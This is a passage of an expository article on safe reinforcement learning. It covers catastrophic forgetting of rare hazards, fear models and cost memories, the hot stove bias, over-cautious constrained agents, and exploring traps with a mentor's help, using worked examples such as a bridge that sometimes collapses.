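| Random choice of actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters, and also removing the randomness in the agent's choices cut it to zero. Removing only the randomness raised the rate. One plausible reason is that once training has made the forbidden move the most probable one in some situation, a deterministic agent takes it every time.

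Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to the forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

The test is good evidence that continued updates cause the relapses. It is weaker evidence that the missing failures cause them, because noisy policy updates could produce similar swings. Switching off learning also doesn't make an agent safe in general, since freezing the weights when the probability was 0.3 would have preserved the mistake.

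### Newer evidence on forgetting

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more directly what happens as old data leave the buffer. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues trained agents to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Two agents, PPO and Drama, had in practice no buffer of old tasks to protect them. PPO is a policy gradient method that discards its data after each round of updates, and Drama trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. Both quickly lost the ability to park in the first kind of space when the task changed. A third agent, SAC, used a replay buffer of a million transitions, and its performance on the first task held up until about step 1.25 million.

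At that point the buffer still contained 250,000 transitions from the first task, a quarter of the total, so the decline began well before the old data had disappeared. Bridge collapses make up only 0.1% of the buffer even when the agent crosses at every step, although a single hazard may be easier to retain than a whole parking skill.

The networks were large enough to hold all four skills, since when Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks throughout training, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. They also trained the PPO agent with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. At best, EWC reduced the average drop in success on earlier tasks only from 90 to 76 percentage points.

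Relearning a lesson doesn't reliably make it last. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a PPO agent alternately on two small grid worlds. In each cycle, the agent trained on the harder one until it solved it in 80% of tests, then on an empty grid until its success rate on the harder one fell to 10% or less. In some runs the agent took longer to forget with each repetition, but in others it forgot and relearned at regular intervals.

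Forgetting can also go unnoticed during training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a language model to fix software bugs and later retested it on tasks it had last practised before step 350. Between steps 350 and 500, its average reward on these tasks fell from roughly 0.95 to 0.85, and the share it solved in all four attempts fell from about 0.87 to 0.70. The usual training statistic covered only the tasks still in use, so it did not show the decline. Some of the decline came from badly formatted or unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge of how to fix bugs.

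Similarly, an agent that takes the detour every day earns normal-looking rewards while its estimate for the bridge drifts, and the first visible sign of trouble may be a collapse. A designer could check for this drift by regularly testing the network on stored dangerous states.

These experiments involve changes of task, not rare accidents. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with safety. In one of its benchmarks, a simulated robot arm performs a series of household-style tasks next to a coffee mug and incurs a cost for tipping it. The researchers tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that tries to keep each policy update within a cost limit. Violations jumped when the arm moved from a task with a tap to one with a button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They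 jumped again when the arm returned to the button task.

The first jump may only mean that the arm had not yet learned to do the new task safely. The second is better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already learned to do that task with fewer violations.

Coursey and colleagues also combined EWC with a penalty for costs. This agent, Safe EWC, avoided the jumps but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An agent that accomplishes little has fewer chances to break the rule, so the result doesn't show that Safe EWC remembered the rule while working normally.

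A second variant dropped the penalty and gave the strongest protection to weights associated with low-cost behaviour. On a running robot with a speed limit, this variant's total cost was about 6,300, almost the same as ordinary EWC's, while Safe EWC's was about 390. Protecting old weights did little for safety when the reward gave the agent no reason to slow down.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues proposed to keep the memory of danger outside the value network. Alongside the usual agent, they train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the last k states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. Each training batch for the fear model contains half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled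 0. Because catastrophes are rare, the agent can afford to store the danger states permanently, and they remain half of the training data however seldom new ones arrive. (Several later replay schemes also keep failures in a second buffer.)

The fear model's output F(s′), a number between 0 and 1, then lowers the target for the value estimate:

R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − φF(s′)

Here φ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty. The agent is penalized in every state that resembles the run-up to an earlier disaster, even if its replay buffer no longer contains any disasters. Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they raised φ gradually from zero.

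Changing the reward could make the agent learn the wrong policy, so they also proved a limit on how much reward it could lose. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task is in a danger state on at most a fraction δ of its steps. An optimal policy for the modified task then loses at most φδ in average reward per step compared with that original policy. This is because the fear penalties lower the original policy's average reward by at most φδ, and the best policy for the modified task must score at least as well with the penalties included. Removing the penalties cannot lower its score.

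If the fear factor is 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and the best policy spends one step in 10,000 in danger, the maximum loss is 0.004 per step. If it spends one step in 40 in danger, the maximum loss is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that good policies stay away from danger. It is not obvious that they do in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest right next to the edge.

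The bridge with r = 100 violates the assumption, because the best policy crosses it every time. Suppose the agent passes through a state called "on the bridge" just before a crossing succeeds or fails, and the fear radius is 1. If the agent always crosses, both buffers contain only this state, and a well-trained fear model gives it a score of 0.5, although the real hazard is 0.001. The half-and-half batches keep rare failures in the training data, but they also stop the score from being a true probability. A fear factor of just 0.2 is then enough to make the agent choose the detour, even though crossing is better.

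Lipton and colleagues tested the method in five environments:

| Environment | Fear radius | Fear factor | Result compared with the plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | 40 | Falls stopped within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | not given | Far fewer failures |
| Seaquest | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, fewer lost lives |
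| Freeway | 5 | 0.5 | Rapid learning, where the plain agent scored nothing |

In Cart-Pole, the fear radius made a large difference. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate scores of 0.1 to 0.5, which gradually steered the agent away from danger. The researchers therefore widened the radius to 20.

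The Atari results are harder to interpret as evidence about forgetting. The researchers counted every lost life as a catastrophe, but in Seaquest the agent earned more points and still died about as often. They suggest that it may have found a strategy that trades lives for points, and that a fear factor of 0.5 was too small to discourage this. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain agent never scored within the few thousand episodes allowed. It had no good policy to forget, so the benefit of the fear penalty must have come from the extra guidance during early learning.

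They also tried a simpler remedy, in which the agent replayed catastrophic states more often than others. This did not improve on the plain agent, and they concluded that the agent needs to learn about the danger zone, the states leading up to a catastrophe. Replaying a catastrophe teaches the agent that the last step was bad, but the effect of the penalty still has to spread back through the value estimates of earlier states, which the agent may seldom replay.

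*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a similarly disappointing result with a different method. Its agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. The researchers saved the starting states of episodes that had ended badly and sometimes restarted the agent from them. This made the agent more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. Slower progress could have offset the benefit of fewer crashes, so the result doesn't rule out a gain in safety.

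### A memory of costly states

An agent with a cost critic may also return to danger because the critic underestimates the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the underestimation to how such agents choose actions. When the agent exceeds its budget, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost. Because the estimates contain errors, the lowest one is more likely than the others to be too low.

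Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. The errors for each action average out to zero, but choosing the minimum makes the estimate too low. The agent then uses that estimate in the target for the previous state, which spreads the error.

Ordinary value estimates have the opposite bias and come out too high, because the agent picks the highest one. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which studies learning from fixed datasets, explains why errors in cost estimates are more dangerous. If the reward estimates are too high by the same amount, the agent still ranks its actions correctly. A cost estimate also has to be right in absolute terms, because the agent compares it with a budget. If the budget is 25 and the critic estimates a true cost of 30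 as 22, the agent will treat an unsafe policy as safe. To reduce this risk, the paper trains several critics and adds a margin to their average, with a larger margin when they disagree more.

Gao and colleagues tested two existing methods, CPO and the version of the multiplier that Stooke and colleagues had adapted from industrial control, by comparing their estimated costs with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training.

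Their own method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the agent incurred a cost. It compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers and compares the agent's current state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. For a neighbour at distance ℓ, the similarity is

K = 0.001 / (ℓ² + 0.001)

This equals 1 for an identical state, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.03 and roughly 0.001 at a distance of 1. The square root of the summed similarities, after rescaling, becomes the intrinsic cost c′. The target for the cost critic is then

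c + βc′ + γQ_C(s′, a′)

where c is the cost from the environment, Q_C is the critic's estimate and β sets the weight of the memory. States near past violations therefore look more expensive.

A fixed addition could make the critic too pessimistic, so MICE adjusts β after each update. Write e for the critic's estimate minus the true cost, which the method approximates from recent episodes. The new weight is

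β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − ηe/c′))

where n is the number of updates so far. When the critic underestimates the cost, e is negative and β tends to rise. When the critic overestimates it, β falls. The factor γⁿ shrinks the memory's influence over time, so that the critic can settle on the true cost.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four simulated tasks in which a robot navigates around hazards or within boundaries, and four in which a robot runs under a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds, and the cost limit was 25. In the running tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, it exceeded the limit much less than the other methods, with similar or higher rewards. When the researchers replaced the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.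 So the benefit came from where the method added cost, not just from greater caution.

The other comparison addressed the underestimation of costs. A common way to avoid overestimating rewards is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. The equivalent for costs is to use the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. MICE brought the error close to zero.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory also protects against catastrophic forgetting, but this protection may not last. The memory holds unsafe states that the policy from the previous round of training collected, because the researchers wanted it to match current behaviour. A policy that has stopped making a mistake therefore stops adding examples of it. The factor γⁿ also reduces the memory's weight. With γ = 0.99, this factor is below 0.0001 after 1,000 updates. Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer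 keeps old failures permanently, so it is better suited to preventing forgetting.

The convergence proof doesn't settle the matter either. Like the proof for Q-learning, it assumes a table and shrinking step sizes, and an agent with those would not have the problems of washing-out or neural network forgetting. The tests did use neural networks, but their limit of 25 per episode allows regular violations. They show that MICE helps when violations are common, but not whether it would help with a bridge that collapses once in 1,000 crossings.

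### Recognising a catastrophe after the fact

Both remedies need a reliable signal that something has gone wrong. Lipton and colleagues describe the ability to recognise a catastrophe after it happens as a small amount of prior knowledge. That was true in their games, where the program records each lost life. Gao and colleagues likewise received exact costs from the simulator.

Outside a simulator, the signal may be wrong, late or missing. False alarms matter most when the real event is rare. If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a collapse and a sensor wrongly reports a collapse on 1% of safe crossings, the danger buffer will collect about ten false alarms for every real collapse. Even if the sensor were wrong on only 0.1% of safe crossings, about half the entries would be false alarms.

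A late signal causes a different error. With a fear radius of 5, the agent labels the last five states before the alarm as dangerous. If a robot damages a pipe and the leak becomes noticeable an hour later, those five states have nothing to do with the accident, and the agent stores the states that caused it in the safe buffer. A wider radius might include the real cause, but it would also label many harmless states as dangerous.

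Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs can be noisy, so they propose storing a state when its expected total future cost exceeds a threshold, which reduces the influence of one faulty reading. But if the cost critic estimates that future cost, the memory will miss some of the very states whose danger the critic underestimates.

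## Why do some agents avoid dangerous regions altogether while others underrate the danger?

An agent that forgets a justified penalty returns to a bridge it should avoid, but agents can also misjudge risky regions without forgetting anything. In over-avoidance, an agent stays out of a region even though entering it would be worth the risk. In under-avoidance, it enters too often because it underestimates the danger. Both errors arise because an agent's estimate of an option determines how often it tries that option, and therefore how much evidence it gathers to correct the estimate.

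### The hot stove effect

The best-known explanation for over-avoidance is the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. It is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. Denrell and March were writing about people and organisations, but their argument applies to any learner that repeats what has worked. Such a learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates, so disappointing results correct the estimate, but it stops choosing an option it underestimates, so that estimate stays wrong. The remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates, mainly of risky or new options.

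*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners tend to underestimate an option if they sample it less after poor early results, even if they never abandon it. In the paper's example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and only one more if not. The final estimate is the average of all the samples. The true value is 0, but the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

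The bias arises because the weight of the first two samples in the final estimate depends on how many samples follow. If the first two average 1, they add up to 2, and the next ten samples add 0 on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, only one more sample follows, and the expected final estimate is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one, so the estimate is too low on average.

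For a learner that takes k samples first, then h more if their average is above c and l more if it isn't, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)) × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. With c = 0, the error grows in proportion to σ, so payoffs five times as variable give an average of −0.705. The sign flips if l is larger than h. A learner that responds to a bad start by investigating further will overestimate the option.

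Denrell then proves a general theorem. Let the payoffs have any distribution with mean u. The learner averages k samples to get x̄, then takes n more, where n is at least 1 and depends on x̄. If n strictly increases with x̄, the expected final average is below u. If n strictly decreases with x̄, the expected final average is above u. The proof is short. Let w = k/(k + n) be the share of the first k samples in the final total. Then

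expected final average = u + Cov(x̄, w)

When a better start leads to more sampling, w falls as x̄ rises, so the covariance is negative. The bias vanishes as the number of samples grows, but it can be large before then. Denrell proves the same result for a learner that updates with a constant step size, as the agent does for the bridge, provided that the learner's starting estimate is correct.

Better statistics remove only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who know how the true values of options are distributed and allow for the size of their samples. Their estimates are unbiased on average, because a Bayesian's estimate after the first samples is already the best forecast of the later one, but most still finish too low. In simulations with the same rule of two samples and then ten or one, 53.4% of learners ended with a negative estimate, or 57.7% with noisier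 payoffs, even though the true means came from a normal distribution centred on zero. The average still balances because the pessimists' small samples keep their estimates only mildly negative, while the optimists have larger samples and can hold more extreme estimates.

An agent can learn to avoid risk in the long run because it rarely retries options that look bad. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) analyses an ε-greedy agent that chooses between a sure payoff and risky options with the same mean and symmetric distributions. The agent ends up choosing the sure payoff almost all the time. It tries a risky option at nearly every step while that option looks better, so its estimate of the option's payoff changes quickly. Once the estimate falls below the sure payoff, the agent rarely tries the option and the estimate hardly changes. The risky option therefore looks worse most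 of the time. In the paper's simulations, agents still avoided risk when the payoffs were asymmetric, but less completely.

### Both errors on the bridge

At r = 100, the agent should cross, but if η = 0.1, a single collapse lowers its estimate of the value of crossing to −9.1. A purely greedy agent then never crosses again, so it never gets the experience that would correct its estimate.

After a collapse, an agent that explores with ε = 0.05 crosses the bridge on only 2.5% of steps. It needs 38 safe crossings before it prefers the bridge again, which take about 1,520 steps. It then crosses on nearly every step until the next collapse, about 1,026 steps later on average. Over a long run, the agent prefers the wrong route about 60% of the time.

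The fading of the penalty, which did so much harm at r = 1,000, rescues the agent here. Denrell and March noticed the same trade-off. Learners that adapt more slowly, act less precisely or remember less reliably are more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

Until it sees a collapse, the agent makes the opposite error and overrates the bridge. It has a 90% chance of seeing no collapse in 100 crossings, and a 50% chance of seeing none in 693. At r = 100 the error does no harm, because crossing is the right choice anyway, but at r = 1,000 the agent keeps crossing a bridge worth −0.001. Continued sampling eventually corrects the overestimate, as expected from the hot stove argument, but only through a collapse. If training ends after 693 crossings, half of all agents go into use without having seen one.

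A version of Denrell's two-stage rule produces both errors in one group of agents. Suppose many agents each cross the bridge ten times at r = 100. Those that see no collapse cross 490 more times, and the others only ten more. Each agent then averages its rewards. The mean of these averages is 0.851, below the true value of 0.899, which is consistent with the theorem. But 61% of the agents have seen no collapse in 500 crossings and value the bridge at 1. The other 39% value it at less than 0.8 and would take the detour. The 1% of agents whose bridge collapsed in the first ten crossings have estimates of around −4, which lowers the mean.

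Most learners' estimates ended up too low in Denrell's example with normal payoffs, but most end up too high on the bridge because its payoffs are negatively skewed, with nearly all slightly above the mean and a very few far below it. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) develops a theory in which a learner whose only goal is a high average payoff may come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble of equal expected value when payoffs are symmetric, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. When the gamble is negatively skewed, the learner may become risk-seeking instead.

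The theory also implies that learners take more risks if they can see what reward the option they rejected would have given. In the bridge example, an agent that took the detour but watched one other traveller cross the bridge at every step would see its 38 safe crossings in 38 steps instead of 1,520.

### Rare losses in human decisions

People who learn about a risk from experience also tend to underrate it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between two options. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to sample the outcomes, before choosing one button for real money.

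The problem most like the bridge offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the probabilities chose it, compared with only 28% of those who sampled.

Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student drew 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each option, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across all six problems in the study, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

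Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe the dispute in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the effect to sampling error, whereas others argued that decisions from experience need their own theory. Hertwig and colleagues also examined a second possible cause, that people give too much weight to what they saw most recently. An agent with a constant step size likewise weights recent outcomes more heavily than older ones.

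### Early penalties in a neural network

Because a neural network's estimates share weights, an early penalty can lower the values of a whole region, including parts that are safe.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on Island Navigation, a grid world where an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a positive reward. The researchers made four versions with different starts, goals and shorelines, and picked one at random for each episode so the agent couldn't memorise a route.

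One deep Q-network saw only an image of the grid, while a second also received the distance from its current cell to the nearest water. The agent that received the distance learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells further inland, and it reached the goal. The agent that saw only the image learned low values everywhere. It explored at first, but then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start, which was the closest it could come to standing still because the game has no action for staying put. It continued until the episode timed out after 100 steps.

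Mani and colleagues attribute the failure to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences on what it learns later. The agent receives penalties early and retreats, so it collects too little data to discover that most of the island is safe. The reward scheme makes the retreat worse because an agent that has never reached the goal has seen only penalties and zeros, and the best policy it can infer from that data is to pace near the start.

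Penalties alone can't explain the result, because both agents faced the same ones. The agent that failed also lacked an easy way to tell dangerous cells from safe ones. The experiment is less informative about rare hazards, since an agent that steps into the water always fails. It shows how widely a penalty's effect can spread, but an agent on the bridge also has to estimate a small probability.

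A stricter cost limit can have a similar effect. Mani and colleagues used CPO to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a target position, and counted a dropped pen as a cost of 1. As they lowered the cost limit, the hand dropped fewer pens but became worse at the task. At a limit of 0.01, which allows about one drop in 100 episodes, it learned nothing about turning the pen and stopped moving.

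They interpret this as another case of primacy bias, but a simpler explanation is that a hand that hasn't yet learned to turn a pen has almost no way to meet such a limit except by keeping still. The limit would then block learning even if early failures had no lasting effect.

If early experience is the problem, one remedy is to reset the network during training so it can learn afresh. Nikishin and colleagues, who described primacy bias in 2022, proposed this for ordinary tasks. When Mani and colleagues tried it with a deep Q-network in a task with failures, the agent failed far more often during training and did not perform significantly better. A reset removes justified caution along with unjustified caution. Mani and colleagues instead keep the network and add a learned prediction of how close each state is to danger.

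### Agents that stay safe by doing very little

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) provides evidence from a wider range of tasks. It is a benchmark of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the screen image. In the normal setting, the agent has a cost budget for each episode. In the hard-constraint setting, the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode or causes a severe loss, such as dropping everything the agent has collected.

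The researchers tested three PPO-based agents under hard constraints. One adjusted a multiplier, one subtracted costs from its reward as a fixed penalty, and one ignored costs. The table shows each agent's average reward on the easiest level, and the multiplier agent's reward when it had a budget.

| Task | Multiplier, with budget | Multiplier, hard | Penalty, hard | Costs ignored, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
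| Collect weapons without overloading | 7.51 | 0.01 | 5.19 | 13.97 |
| Collect items without touching lava | 42.40 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 15.47 |
| Collect medicine and avoid poison | 36.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 18.09 |
| Shoot enemies and spare bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 10.12 |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 147.24 | 194.4 | 37.00 | 38.40 |
| Blow up barrels without hurting anyone | 21.49 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 3.73 |

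In five of the six tasks, the multiplier agent earned almost nothing. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the cost of risky exploration made it too cautious. They had designed every task so that an agent could earn rewards without incurring any costs.

The multiplier's update rule suggests another reason some agents avoid dangerous regions altogether. When the permitted level of failure is zero, the agent can't go below it, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. The penalty therefore doesn't ease after an agent starts avoiding a region, and the agent gains no new incentive to return.

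The cave is the exception, because there the multiplier agent learned to reach the bottom without a single fall. One likely reason is that the easiest level has a staircase with steps small enough to be harmless, and the agent earns an immediate reward for every bit of depth, so it can discover the safe route gradually.

The penalised agent made the opposite error in the same cave. It leapt off the edge, earned 37 points on the way down and incurred a cost of 10 when it landed. If the researchers kept their default setting, in which one unit of cost cancels one point of reward, the agent still gained 27 points from the leap. In the medicine task, the same type of agent collected almost nothing. A fixed penalty can be too small for one task and too large for another.

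Tomilin and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty in the normal setting. In the medicine task, the reward fell from 95 to 57 to 18 to 0 as they weighted costs by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 reduced the cost from 6 to almost nothing, but it also stopped the agent from collecting any medicine.

An agent with a cost budget can recover from excessive caution. The researchers mapped where one agent went as it trained on the medicine task with Stooke and colleagues' version of the multiplier. The agent first wandered at random, then collected medicine recklessly, and then cut its costs by hardly moving. Later it ventured out again and learned to collect medicine while staying within its budget.

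Starting with easier levels also helped. On the hardest level of the medicine task, an agent trained only on that level earned a reward of 6.65, while one that divided the same number of steps equally among the three levels earned 18.82. The second agent also had a higher safety cost, 4.90 compared with 3.89, so its improvement came partly from using more of its budget of about 5. Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the budget to zero for hard constraints, but leave testing this to future work.

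Per-step costs can also encourage inactivity. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and vehicles to reach a target while avoiding unsafe areas and keeping a running cost low. In one navigation task, the cost at each step was three times the squared size of the action, so doing nothing incurred no cost.

Pan and colleagues found that two existing methods, Sauté and CPPO, often kept costs low in that task by staying in safe places and never reaching the target. Sauté, which adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes, had an average cost of 74. CPPO, which limits the average cost of the worst runs, averaged 97, and a plain fixed penalty led to an average of 236. Their own method averaged 62 and still reached the target in 78% of runs.

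That method sets a minimum probability of reaching the target safely while trying to keep costs low. When the researchers lowered the minimum to zero for a hopping robot, it barely moved. With a minimum between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the target at moderate extra cost. Requiring some success prevents an agent from meeting its safety goal by doing nothing. Because an inactive agent can also have few violations, a low violation count is hard to interpret without the success rate.

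### What decides which error an agent makes

The hazard probability p and the penalty r determine both whether avoiding the bridge is an error and how long an agent underrates or overrates the danger. An agent underrates the danger for about 1/p crossings, until the first collapse. With a constant step size, it then overrates the danger for a number of crossings that grows only logarithmically with r. As hazards become rarer, the agent therefore spends more of its time underrating the danger.

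Suppose the bridge collapses once in a million crossings, and the agent again uses η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The agent prefers the bridge more than 99% of the time whether the penalty is 100,000, which makes crossing the right choice, or 1,000,000, which makes it the wrong one. After a collapse, it stays away for about 4,000 steps with the smaller penalty and about 5,000 with the larger, then crosses for about a million steps.

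The step size determines how an agent reacts to a collapse. The next table uses the earlier example of a bridge that fails once in 1,000 crossings. Here r = 100, and the agent should cross. In each row, the agent has seen only safe crossings before the collapse and explores on 2.5% of steps afterwards.

| How the agent learns | Estimate after one collapse | Safe crossings before it returns | Steps away |
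|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | −9.1 | 38 | 1,520 |
| η = 0.01 | −0.01 | 162 | 6,480 |
| η = 0.001 | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average, collapse on crossing 10 | −9.1 | 496 | 19,840 |
| Plain average, collapse on crossing 1,000 | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |

Slower learning does not always help. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the drop smaller, but it slows the recovery even more, so the agent stays away about four times as long. A single collapse leaves the agent's preference unchanged only when η is below about 0.002. Even with η = 0.001, a second collapse soon after the first would push the estimate just below 0.8.

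The order of events matters even when the agent uses a plain average. If the bridge collapses on the tenth crossing, the agent has only nine safe crossings to offset the collapse, so it stops using the bridge. If the bridge collapses on the thousandth, the agent's estimate is exactly right and it keeps crossing. There is a 40% chance that the first collapse comes within 504 crossings, which is early enough to make the agent stop. A greedy agent that stops never tries the bridge again, however good the bridge is.

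An agent that starts out pessimistic can avoid the bridge even without seeing a collapse. Suppose a Bayesian agent initially considers every hazard probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 100 safe crossings, it estimates the hazard at 1 in 102, about ten times the true value. It needs 504 safe crossings before it prefers the bridge at r = 100. If it always takes the route it values more, it takes the detour from the start and never crosses the bridge.

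Doubling the exploration rate halves the time an agent spends over-avoiding. If the agent with η = 0.1 crosses on 5% of steps instead of 2.5%, it returns after 760 steps. But at r = 1,000, where the agent is right to stay away, the same change doubles the number of collapses it causes by exploring.

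## How can an agent explore a dangerous region without paying for every lesson?

An agent corrects a mistaken view of a danger by gathering evidence, some of which comes from accidents. It can recover from losing reward, but not from an accident that destroys it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that this limits what any agent can achieve by exploring on its own.

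The theorem covers agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. In every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the value of such an agent's policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value attainable from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard by doing as well as possible there.

The bridge example shows why such an agent can't avoid traps. Suppose a collapse destroys the agent, and after n safe crossings the agent switches permanently to the detour, which gives a reward of 0.8. Its experience is equally consistent with an environment that gives the maximum reward of 1 forever after crossing n + 1. In that environment, the agent would fall short of the best value by 0.2 forever, which would violate the guarantee. So it has to cross again, and the same argument applies after every crossing. Its chance of surviving n crossings is 0.999ⁿ, which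 is below 0.005% after 10,000 crossings and tends to zero.

The general proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent receiving such rewards could stop exploring. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call this inaccessibility "incapacitation".

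The theorem doesn't specify how soon this happens. Suppose an agent prefers the detour and, at step t, picks a route at random with probability 1/t. It never stops exploring, but after a million steps it has crossed about seven times on average and has a 0.7% chance of having encountered a collapse. It can also learn almost nothing about a hazard of 1 in 1,000 from seven crossings.

An agent can survive by giving up the guarantee. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward than it gains. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or may never give any. Testing the second action is worthwhile at first. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and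 the agent stops testing it, even though the action might still start giving rewards later.

An agent that must avoid a danger it has not yet experienced depends on its initial beliefs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this on a choice between options where the most rewarding one may be a trap. It compares ordinary Bayesian agents with a cautious agent that does not commit to a single probability of danger and picks the option with the best worst case. When the ordinary agents started out believing that the world was mostly safe, they repeatedly chose the trap and had high catastrophe rates. Without outside information, the cautious agent avoided too much, and in a fairly safe world it lost substantially more reward than the ordinary agents did.

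### Asking for help

An agent can ask a mentor what to do instead of learning only from its own failures. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can do this at any step. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the agent's chance of survival. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

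The agent never observes μ, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: if π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

An answer given for a situation x′ is almost as safe in a similar situation x, and L limits how quickly its safety can fall as x gets further from x′.

This assumption is not enough, as a counterexample from Plaut and colleagues shows. They number the situations from 0 to 1 and divide them into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to learn the safe action in the next, so if it asks too rarely, it has to guess in most of them. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action lowers the chance of survival by only 0.000025 on average, but an agent that guesses wrong half the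 time has only about a 4 in a million chance of surviving all million steps. In the worst case, any agent whose share of steps spent asking shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that don't match the mentor's answers. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy selects. If the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

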